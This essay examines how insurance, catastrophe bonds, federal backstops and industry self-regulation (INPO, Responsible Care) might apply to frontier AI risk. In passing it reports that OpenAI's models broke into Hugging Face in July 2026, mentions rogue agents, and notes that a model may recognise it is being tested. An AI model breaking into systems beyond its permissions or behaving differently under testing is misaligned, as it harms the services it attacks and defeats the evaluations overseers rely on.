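Nuclear accidents are so rare that insurers have little experience of them, and a single one could ruin an insurer. When the American government first invited utilities to build reactors, most refused without affordable insurance, and no insurer would cover them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to carry insurance, made clear who would be liable for an accident and offered government money for losses beyond the insurance. Insurers pooled their funds in a joint organisation, American Nuclear Insurers.

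Cover now comes in two layers. The first is a policy that each operator buys from the insurers' pool. If an accident does more damage than the policy covers, all the country's reactor operators contribute to a second layer, whoever caused the accident. The law limits the industry's liability to the total of the two layers. Congress would have to decide how to pay for any further damage.

Like Friedman's plan to make AI developers pay for one another's catastrophes, the second layer gives a careless operator almost no extra reason to take care. If 100 reactors contribute equally, the owner of one pays 1 per cent of the second layer whether the accident happened at its own plant or elsewhere. The operator has more to fear from losing its reactor. But the shared payments give the whole industry a reason to support its system of peer inspections.

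The cap on liability is a subsidy in the economic sense, because operators don't pay for harm above it. For each reactor, it is worth

q(H − L)

a year, where q is the annual chance of an accident that exceeds the cap, H is the harm from such an accident and L is the cap. Suppose the two layers come to $16 billion and the accident does $116 billion of damage. If the chance is one in a million, the subsidy is worth $100,000 a year, which is trivial for a power station. If the chance is one in 10,000, it is worth $10 million.

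Evidence on the true value is mixed. Utilities refused to build without insurance in the 1950s, which suggests that the protection was worth a lot to them, but they may have needed the insurance more than the limit on their liability. There is better evidence on how often reactors fail. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation, whereas a 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 comparison with actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was much closer. But core damage doesn't always release much radiation, so even an accurate estimate of its frequency leaves q uncertain.

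Insurers seem able to recognise a well-run nuclear plant. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those with poor engineering ratings. Trout reports that the insurer's ratings correlate with the public regulator's findings and the industry's own safety index. Serious incidents have become much rarer since the Three Mile Island accident, but public inspectors and other operators were examining the same plants, so it is unknown how much insurers contributed to the decline.

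The insurers still do not cover the largest losses. Adjusted for inflation, the maximum cover they offer is not much higher than in 1957. They do pass less of the risk to other insurers than they used to, which suggests they have become more confident in their prices.

### Terrorism after September 2001

Before the attacks of September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even after earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, more than any previous event. Insurers quickly excluded terrorism from their policies or raised their prices. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. According to Trout and colleagues, the loss of cover froze construction projects and grounded aircraft.

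The government responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the government to sharing very large losses. Insurers then began to model the risk, and Trout finds some evidence that they now charge different industries different prices. The act brought cover back, but there is little sign that insurers made attacks less likely. The owner of an office tower can't stop a hijacking, and adding guards and barriers may just send attackers to another building. A premium discount for such measures could therefore reward the owner without making the public safer.

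Trout concludes that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have recognised, even when they have little data, but badly with dangers they haven't thought of. For example, life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well. But insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not expected long lockdowns, and some had believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. Trout adds that governments and financial markets did not foresee these events either.

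### What a rare catastrophe lacks

Trout expects insurers to do more to prevent catastrophes than small accidents, because firms neglect catastrophes most and so leave insurers more carelessness to correct. An insurer that could lose billions of dollars on one policy also can't safely wait for claims to show it what to charge. People in the industry told Trout that policies worth more than about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

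These are good reasons to expect more effort, but there is little evidence of better results. Trout cites four works to show that insurance reduces catastrophic pollution, and two of them are the fuel-tank studies. Those leaks were too small and too common to count as catastrophes, since a leak cost $125,000 to clean up and several of every 100 sites had one each year.

| What helps insurers prevent accidents | Fuel tanks | Cyberattacks | Nuclear accidents | Terrorism |
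|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough accidents to learn from | Yes | Yes, but attackers change their methods | Few, apart from minor faults | Few |
| Precautions the insurer can check | Yes | Only partly | Yes | Some, at individual buildings |
| Good knowledge of what works | Yes | Limited | Yes | Limited, and mostly outside the customer's control |
| Compulsory cover | Yes | Generally not | Yes | Insurers must offer it, but most customers need not buy it |
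| Losses that insurers can afford | Yes | Not the largest | Only the first layer | Not the largest |

A disaster that happens once in several decades and costs trillions of dollars can't meet the first or last of these conditions, but it can still meet the other three. Nuclear accidents do, because engineers understand reactors well, inspectors can visit them, and the law requires operators to buy insurance.

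A legislature could require frontier AI developers to buy insurance, but insurers would still know too little to judge how safe each developer is. Tests before release are still unreliable, and Schwarcz and Wolff find little agreement on which safeguards work best. An insurer could charge larger developers more, but it could not yet reward careful development as reliably as Michigan's insurers rewarded double-walled tanks.

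## Insuring frontier AI: how much cover exists and what could extend it

Frontier developers can buy ordinary business insurance, but very little of it would help with an accident large enough to ruin them. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, sells a policy against AI model errors that pays up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* article that Hindustan Times carried. In October 2025 OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the *Journal* that the largest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sold it.

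| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $50 million | The most that Munich Re's AI policy pays |
| $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover for new AI risks |
| $20 billion | The most commercial insurance that any one company seems able to buy, for all its risks |
| $100 billion | Direct losses in one scenario of an AI disaster |
| $1.1 trillion | Spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers |

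The $20 billion ceiling comes from Trout, who found that the largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, pay a few billion dollars each. The $1.1 trillion also has to support insurance on American homes, cars and factories. Trout estimates that this insurance adds up to $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover. Insurers can promise that much because few customers claim in the same year, and no insurer would stake its capital on a single technology.

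Trout and colleagues use the $100 billion scenario to show how a disaster can cost the economy far more than it costs its direct victims. They suggest it could reduce American output by several trillion dollars over five years if insurers withdrew cover, investors panicked and businesses stopped adopting AI. The September 2001 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, but only $56 billion of that came from lost lives and property. The AI figures are based partly on models of cyber disasters, so they are an illustration and not a forecast. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could cover very little above $50 billion.

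Some of these writers have a financial interest in the subject, since firms that sell insurance gain when businesses worry about being without it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and his co-authors include staff of insurers, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic described the same shortage to prospective shareholders in an October 2026 filing. It said that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, "may have sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review. It also said it might not be able to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. Investors still valued the company at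 about $2 trillion a few weeks later.

### Taking AI out of ordinary policies

More than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is covered "silently", by older policies that do not mention AI, according to an Aon estimate reported by Hindustan Times. Insurers have not priced this risk into premiums, so a business pays the same whether it supervises its AI agents closely or not at all. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

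Silent cover can also leave the customer uninsured. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised them to check how their policies define a "user". According to CSIS, a policy that defines a user as an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue agent does.

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover claims that a business has injured someone or damaged their property. Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes forms for much of the industry, produced the wording. National Law Review describes three versions. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and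 the third applies to a business's products and completed work. The definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that can create text, images or code, so the exclusions apply to agents as well as chatbots.

These exclusions are optional. More than 60 insurers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI, and regulators have approved over 80 per cent of requests, according to CSIS. Some of those insurers may never use the permission, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. Others want broader exclusions than the standard wording. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because someone suing it mentioned AI. In July Verisk confirmed it was working on exclusions for AI agents. In October Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to insurers calling AI exclusions a "backward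 step" and said it would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere.

Excluding AI risks from a policy can be a step towards insuring them properly, because an insurer that separates them from other risks can start to price them. Older policies offered little protection against an AI catastrophe even before insurers added AI exclusions. Trout finds that they almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

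### Ten thousand customers and one model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80 per cent of the models that businesses build on, according to Trout and colleagues, so one fault could hit thousands of an insurer's customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $100 million. If the losses are independent, their standard deviation is

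$1 million × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99),

or about $10 million. An insurer with $130 million can therefore pay every claim in almost any year.

Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same model and that the losses come only from a fault in it. The insurer still pays $100 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It has to keep about 77 times as much money available, and its customers have to pay for that. Every extra thousand customers adds $1 billion to what it pays in the bad year.

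The risk lies between these extremes. Trout and colleagues point out that each developer offers several models that fail in different ways, and that most software firms keep a competitor's model ready as a backup. A backup helps when a model stops working, but much less when the model gives wrong answers that nobody notices.

Insurers currently set low coverage limits and exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model. To apply that exclusion, they must work out whether the model or the software around it caused the loss, for example by running the same request on the model alone. They often can't determine the cause without detailed logs.

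The developer may not pay either. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, CSIS reports. If a faulty model cost 10,000 customers $1 million each, most of the $10 billion could therefore stay with the customers. (Strangers haven't agreed to these terms, so they could still sue for the full amount.)

### Pricing a risk that keeps changing

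Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but those claims may involve a technology that customers no longer use. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. At that rate, that length would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. Claims can take another year or more to reach the people who set prices.

An insurer relying on old claims might expect too many losses and underestimate the largest ones. AIUC's index of public AI incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, but its index of AI use grew about 4.5-fold a year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80 per cent over the period, though Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy. Meanwhile, the worst cases became more serious, going from a chatbot inventing a refund policy to lawsuits over deaths.

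Trout and colleagues would instead have insurers test the system they are insuring. Performance tests estimate how often it fails in normal work, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack it, shows how badly it can fail. Leaving out adjustments for the system's design, its industry and correlated losses, the premium is

(failure rate × number of tasks × average loss) / (1 − m),

where m is the insurer's profit margin. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 requests a year, makes a costly error in 1 of every 10,000, and each error costs $20,000. The expected loss is $200,000, and with a 20 per cent margin the premium is $250,000. A safeguard that halved the error rate would save the customer $125,000 a year.

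Insurers can use tests to estimate the probability of failures common enough to appear in them. But no practical number of tests could distinguish a 1 in 100,000 chance that a model would cause a pandemic from a 1 in 10 million chance, and the estimate is even less reliable if the model recognises that it is being tested. Auditors can check whether a developer protects its models from theft and investigates incidents, but insurers can't calculate a probability from those findings.

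For catastrophes, insurers would have to rely on scenarios, describing an event, working out who would claim, and estimating the loss to expect once in 100 or 250 years. Lloyd's and researchers at Cambridge have done this for cyber disasters. Secrecy makes this harder for AI, because insurers cannot properly assess a model that its developer releases only to selected users. The broker Gallagher Re, quoted by CSIS, concludes that insurers then have to price "uncertainty rather than risk".

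Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that even crude prices would help. Premiums that rise with a developer's size or the scale on which it deploys its models would discourage some dangerous activity by making expansion more expensive. But they would not reward a developer for taking precautions.

### A compulsory policy and a mutual insurer

CSIS notes that Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on nuclear operators' insurance. Trout proposes a narrow version that only frontier developers would have to buy, and only against a few named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and insurers could not exclude engineered weapons or failures of critical infrastructure.

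Developers could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it. A captive moves money from one part of a company to another, so no independent insurer has a reason to check the developer's work. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives.

Ordinary insurers probably would not sell such large policies. After talking to insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer hundreds of millions of dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. He expects that they would not offer much more than $500 million. He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, the government could force existing insurers to share the risk in a pool, which would probably charge more.

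At annual premiums of 6 to 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Anthropic took in that much every day or two in 2026. Even if the most careful developer paid 6 per cent and the least careful paid 10, the $80 million difference would be less than one day of revenue lost to a delayed release.

The mutual would have more influence through its conditions than through its prices. It could send inspectors, set minimum safeguards and pay for research that no developer would fund alone. If the law required insurance to build frontier models, the mutual could also stop a developer from building them by refusing cover.

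American law limits that last power. It exempts insurers from many antitrust rules but not from the ban on boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily shut out a competitor. The developers would also own the insurer that inspected them, and they might all prefer standards that are cheap to meet. Trout acknowledges that an insurer with a monopoly might even oppose higher safety standards, because they would make it easier to sue members that fell short. If five members each paid $200 million a year, the mutual would need two years before it could pay one full claim, unless members contributed capital at the start or it bought insurance of its own.

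The $2 billion limit would also cap the mutual's financial incentive to promote safety, much as a developer's assets cap the developer's incentive. A $3 trillion accident would cost the mutual no more than a $3 billion one. Trout thinks that safety efforts hardly increase as potential damage rises above a certain level. That is more plausible for precautions that prevent an accident than for those that limit its damage.

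Compulsory insurance could also create work for firms like AIUC, Trout's employer, which sells AI insurance and a safety standard for AI agents. But he completed this research before joining, and the company did not fund it.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors have far more money than insurers, and catastrophe bonds already use some of it to cover hurricane and earthquake damage. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined AI disaster occurred, the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it.

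The yearly coupon, as a share of the fund, would be

L + kL,

where L is the share that investors expect to lose in an average year and k measures the extra reward they demand for taking the risk. AI Frontiers assumes that L is 2 per cent and k is between 4 and 6, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14 per cent. An independent safety index would then raise the cost for developers with worse practices.

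Suppose a developer issues $100 million of bonds and k is 5. With L at 2 per cent, it pays $12 million a year. If an audit finds poor security and investors raise their expected loss to 3 per cent a year, the coupon rises to 18 per cent and the developer pays $18 million. The expected annual loss rises by only $1 million, but the developer would save $6 million a year by regaining its old rating. The extra reward for investors therefore makes the cover expensive but also strengthens the developer's incentive to improve its security.

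The sums are still tiny for a large developer such as Anthropic, which took in $6 million in little more than an hour in 2026. AI Frontiers expects the first bonds to raise $350 million to $500 million in total, with five developers each paying about $10 million a year. It thinks the market could reach $5 billion within years, but that would cover only a twentieth of a $100 billion disaster.

Defining when the bonds should pay is also hard. Payment could wait for a court's decision, which would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment but could happen without causing any harm. The bonds could also pay whenever AI losses across the industry passed a threshold. This would avoid arguments about blame, but a developer would bear less of the cost of its own carelessness.

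Investors might demand a higher return because an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares at the same time. Somebody would also have to assess each developer before investors could price its bonds. Trout and colleagues therefore don't think bonds can replace insurers' inspections of customers, and note that bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover. AI Frontiers argues that a failure to sell the bonds would be a sign that the danger was greater than developers had assumed. It could equally mean that investors didn't know how to judge the danger.

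### A federal backstop

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI catastrophes, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. Private insurers would pay first, then the industry as a whole, then the government. Trout and colleagues put the first layer of the nuclear scheme at about $500 million and the second at about $13 billion. If the AI layers were the same size, taxpayers would pay about $86.5 billion of a $100 billion disaster.

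A backstop could keep the economy running after such a disaster by giving insurers the confidence to keep selling the lower layers. Its effect on safety depends on whether it also limits what developers owe. At present, a developer worth $2 trillion might have to pay the whole $100 billion if its victims won in court. If an AI law limited liability to the first two layers, as Price-Anderson does, and five developers shared the second layer equally, the one that caused the disaster would pay $2.6 billion plus its premiums. This would cut its potential loss in court by about 97 per cent. The government could avoid reducing the developer's liability by paying the victims quickly and then recovering the money from the developer.

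Trout and colleagues want the government to make its layer of cover conditional, for example by having developers meet security requirements, disclose information or pay a premium. The government could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of whether models help people make weapons. Trout and colleagues warn against copying the terrorism insurance backstop, which they call a straight subsidy and which may have caused moral hazard.

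The nuclear model is also hard to apply to AI. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places, so it is usually clear when one has had an accident. AI models run inside millions of business processes, and officials would have to decide which losses came from the same fault. A vague law would lead to years of litigation. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a war exclusion applied to a $1.4 billion claim, and settled only in January 2024.

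CSIS proposes first collecting data on AI incidents and licensing independent organisations to verify AI systems, because Congress can't sensibly set the size of the layers without better information. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the licensing idea, sponsored the research. CSIS argues that if private insurance develops well enough, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But if the backstop made developers less careful, the public would bear more risk even before anyone made a claim.

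### The state as insurer of last resort

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers directly and charge them in advance. For each training run above a certain size, a developer would have to pay a fee based on the probability of a disaster and the damage it would do. For a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the full expected harm is $1 billion. The government would estimate the damage, and the probability would come from a survey of experts, including the developers.

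Developers know a lot about the risk but have a reason to understate it. The survey would therefore use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which experts give their own answer and also predict what the others will say. Experts earn a reward if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if the experts predict that 10 per cent of them will answer "1 in 1,000" and 25 per cent do, those who gave that answer earn a reward. In theory, experts can expect the largest reward by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too. Independent experts would make up most of the panel, and the government could ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee.

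Trout would use part of the fees to match developers' contributions to safety research that several of them want. Under the usual formula for this kind of matching, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $25 million, including $20 million from the government, whereas the government would add nothing to $5 million from a single developer.

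The survey can reward experts for honest answers, but those answers may still be wrong. If the experts all underestimated the disaster's probability by a factor of ten, the fee would be ten times too low. Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. If it depended on nothing else, a developer could lower it only by training a smaller model, and safety work on a given model would not reduce it. Trout criticises old nuclear fees for the same weakness, since they rose with a reactor's power output however carefully the operator ran it.

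### When nobody is left to collect

The four proposals differ most when the disaster is human extinction, because no one could then claim on a policy.

| Proposal | Who pays before a disaster | Who pays after a survivable disaster | Would the price include the risk of extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cover from a mutual | Developers | The mutual, up to its limit | No, because it would never have to pay |
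| Catastrophe bonds | Developers | Investors, up to the size of the fund | No, because investors would lose everything anyway |
| Federal backstop | Developers, through premiums | Insurers, then the industry, then taxpayers | Only if the government chose to charge for it |
| State insurer with risk-based fees | Developers | The government | Yes, if the survey asks about it |

The government could not pay claims after an extinction either, but its fee would still change the developer's decision because the developer pays it before training the model. Trout accepts that the scheme is then no longer really insurance and calls the premiums "effectively a Pigouvian tax", a charge for the harm an activity is expected to do to others.

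If the loss of every American life counts as $3,300 trillion, as in the earlier example, the fee for a 1 in a million chance of extinction is $3.3 billion. For a 1 in 1,000 chance, it is $3.3 trillion, which is more than Anthropic is worth. If a developer would pay at most $10 billion to train a model, the fee would stop any training run with a risk above about 1 in 330,000. Experts could disagree about whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 without changing the outcome, because the fee would be too high either way. A fee this high works like a ban and gives developers a strong reason to move their training to a country that doesn't charge it.

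The other proposals can reduce the risk of extinction only indirectly. A mutual that makes developers guard their models against theft, to avoid a $2 billion claim, also makes it harder for someone to steal a model and do something much worse. As with damages for near misses, the benefit depends on how far small and large disasters share causes. The mutual has no financial reason to pay for a precaution that would help only in a disaster with no survivors.

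## Voluntary standards, and what changes when law stands behind them

An insurer can make inspections and minimum safeguards a condition of cover. Firms in many industries also agree on such conditions among themselves voluntarily. Underwriters Laboratories' standards, for instance, spread because buyers looked for its mark. An industry's own standards can draw on knowledge that officials lack, and members can update them quickly. But a firm that joins by choice can ignore the rules, help to write lenient ones, or leave when compliance becomes expensive.

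### Why firms join, and why they cheat

According to Nash, who studied environmental codes, American trade associations have imposed them on their members only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or unable to control themselves. In those industries, one firm's accident can bring strict regulation on all the others. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Firms may also join to learn better methods from other members.

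Suppose ten firms adopt a standard that costs each of them $10 million a year to follow. Every firm that follows it improves the industry's reputation, which is worth $3 million to each of the ten. If all of them comply, each spends $10 million and gains $30 million. But a firm that quietly stops complying saves $10 million and loses only $3 million. If the other members would detect this with probability q and impose a penalty F, then complying pays (in millions of dollars) when

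3 + qF > 10.

With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $70 million. With no penalty, a firm has a financial reason to comply only if its own share of the benefit exceeds the $10 million it spends. That might be true of a very large company whose name the public associates with the whole industry.

Careless firms may also be especially keen to join, because membership can make a firm with a poor record look careful even if it changes little.

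### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island convinced the owners of American reactors that another one could end the industry. Taylor and Wolak (2012) recount in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that one chief executive told the others that each operator was "a hostage of every other licensee". In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects its members' plants. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since.

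INPO's teams include engineers on loan from other utilities. They assess a plant's staff, equipment, procedures and management against standards that often exceed the legal minimum, and give the plant a grade. INPO carried out more than 1,200 of these reviews between 1980 and 2010. At a yearly meeting, INPO's president showed all the chief executives how each company had scored, starting with the best, a method one of them called "management by embarrassment".

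At first INPO sent its written reports to the whole industry. Executives worried about the consequences of blunt criticism, so the inspectors softened their criticism. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner, and James Ellis, who later ran the institute, said this led to more candid discussions.

INPO's grades also affect what its members pay for insurance, because the utilities' mutual insurer reads the evaluations. INPO can suspend a member that refuses to cooperate, which would limit that company's ability to buy insurance. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes suspension as a serious threat to a utility's continued operation and adds that INPO had never needed to use it.

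INPO can't close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can. The case of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows why that power matters. Two INPO evaluations, a year apart, found serious problems that a stern letter to the chief executive and a private meeting did not solve. INPO then set up a panel of industry figures, who criticised the senior managers so harshly that the company's board pushed them into early retirement. The new managers made the changes INPO wanted. Taylor and Wolak present this as an example of how INPO can enforce its recommendations, but the board was also under pressure from the NRC, which had ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

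American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. INPO reported that by 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 per cent and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. In the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO puts median output above 93 per cent, though it records a rise in emergency shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024.

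It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. Taylor and Wolak list several other causes. The NRC changed its oversight after the accident. The number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012, which put more plants under experienced operators. New pricing rules also rewarded owners for keeping their reactors running. Reactors earn more when they avoid unexpected shutdowns, so much of what INPO asked for was probably profitable anyway.

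Unplanned outages fell most at the plants that had been at greatest risk of them. Pressure on the worst performers could explain that pattern, but so could the fact that those plants had the most room to improve.

### Why other industries have not copied INPO

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a national commission recommended that the oil industry create a similar body. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* describes the parallels the commission saw between the two industries. In both, a company's reputation can depend on the worst firm in the business, no company can operate without the government's permission, and officials can't match the industry's technical knowledge. Frontier AI shares the dependence on reputation and the gap in technical knowledge, but an American developer needs no licence to train or release a model.

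Ellis doubted that other industries could copy INPO. In his slides for a 2015 talk, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, he gave four reasons why the model works and can't be replicated. Nuclear utilities had lived through a single transforming crisis, served different regions and so competed little, used almost identical technology, and had no trade secrets to protect from one another.

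AI developers differ on all four counts. They compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, and no AI accident has yet frightened the industry as Three Mile Island frightened the utilities. Their one advantage is that there are even fewer of them. INPO has 22 members, and a body for frontier AI could start with five or six.

### Responsible Care, a standard without penalties

The chemical industry's crisis began in 1984, when an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

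The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But the codes specified procedures rather than results. One code required members to keep reducing waste, for example, which a company could in principle have done by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report, which no outsider had to check. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

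King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

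A big plant usually pollutes more than a small one, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each plant, King and Lenox therefore estimated the emissions E* that would be normal for its size and type of product, and subtracted them from its actual emissions E. A plant's improvement in a given year was the fall in

E − E*,

which they had put on a standard scale. They then estimated how membership affected the improvement, after allowing for a firm's size, visibility and initial pollution. A positive number in the table would mean that members improved faster than non-members.

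| Comparison | Effect of membership | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that were members against firms that were not | −0.045 | −0.072 to −0.018 |
| The same firms before and after joining or leaving | −0.070 | −0.148 to 0.008 |
| Members' plants against other plants | −0.021 | −0.037 to −0.005 |
| The same plants before and after their owners joined or left | −0.009 | −0.050 to 0.032 |

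All four estimates are negative, but only the first and third are statistically significant. The before-and-after comparisons rely on the few firms that joined or left after the programme began. King and Lenox therefore claim with confidence only that members did not improve faster than non-members. The ranges mostly exclude a large benefit.

Members were also dirtier than average for their size and products when the programme began, as one would expect if firms with poor records joined for protection. The industry's total pollution fell by nearly half over the decade, and fell faster after 1990, but almost all the acceleration came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that activists and regulators may have turned their attention to firms outside the programme. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

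A later study with more years of data found worse results for Responsible Care. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside it.

### Why accidents may be different

The same two economists reached almost the opposite conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69 per cent, or 2.99 per 100 plants each year. This is the best evidence that a voluntary standard can work without penalties, and accidents resemble the risks that worry AI researchers more than routine pollution does.

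The size of the effect is very uncertain. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had to separate the effect of the programme from the kind of firm that joined it. To do this, they used the fact that firms under pressure from pollution regulators were more likely to join, which works only if that pressure did not also make plants safer in other ways. When they instead compared members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15 per cent if the starting rate was the same. This smaller reduction still saved $180 million a year.

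The two results are compatible if a chemical company has more to lose from an explosion than from steady pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and can kill its staff, while toxic emissions mostly affect the neighbours. A programme that only shares good methods would then help most with accidents, which its members already want to prevent.

Adding an independent auditor to a voluntary scheme does not guarantee better safety. From 2005, Responsible Care required members to obtain certification from an independent auditor. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of certification on how often accidents happened or how severe they were, though they may have missed a small effect.

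A scheme can also protect reputations without making anyone safer. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that the harm a chemical accident did to other firms in the industry grew after a major crisis and shrank after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. This protected the members, but it also gave each of them less reason to care how the others behaved. INPO's members kept that reason, because an accident at one member's nuclear plant would still have hurt the rest.

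In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes from his research that effective programmes usually depend on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outsiders to check compliance. INPO had both a regulator and inspectors who knew how to run a reactor, while Responsible Care began with no outside enforcer or inspectors.

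### What AI developers have promised

AI developers' promises look more like early Responsible Care. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework setting out the level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they couldn't do this. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

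A framework is more useful than a general statement of good intentions, because outsiders can compare what a company does with what it said it would do. But each company chooses its own thresholds and normally judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The commitments include no penalty for breaking them.

The best measurement of compliance concerns eight earlier voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from leading AI companies in 2023, on subjects such as testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's 83 per cent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

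A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the company could have excellent security and keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. But then outsiders can't tell it apart from a company that has done nothing, so the promise can't reassure rivals or the public.

### Promises that depend on rivals

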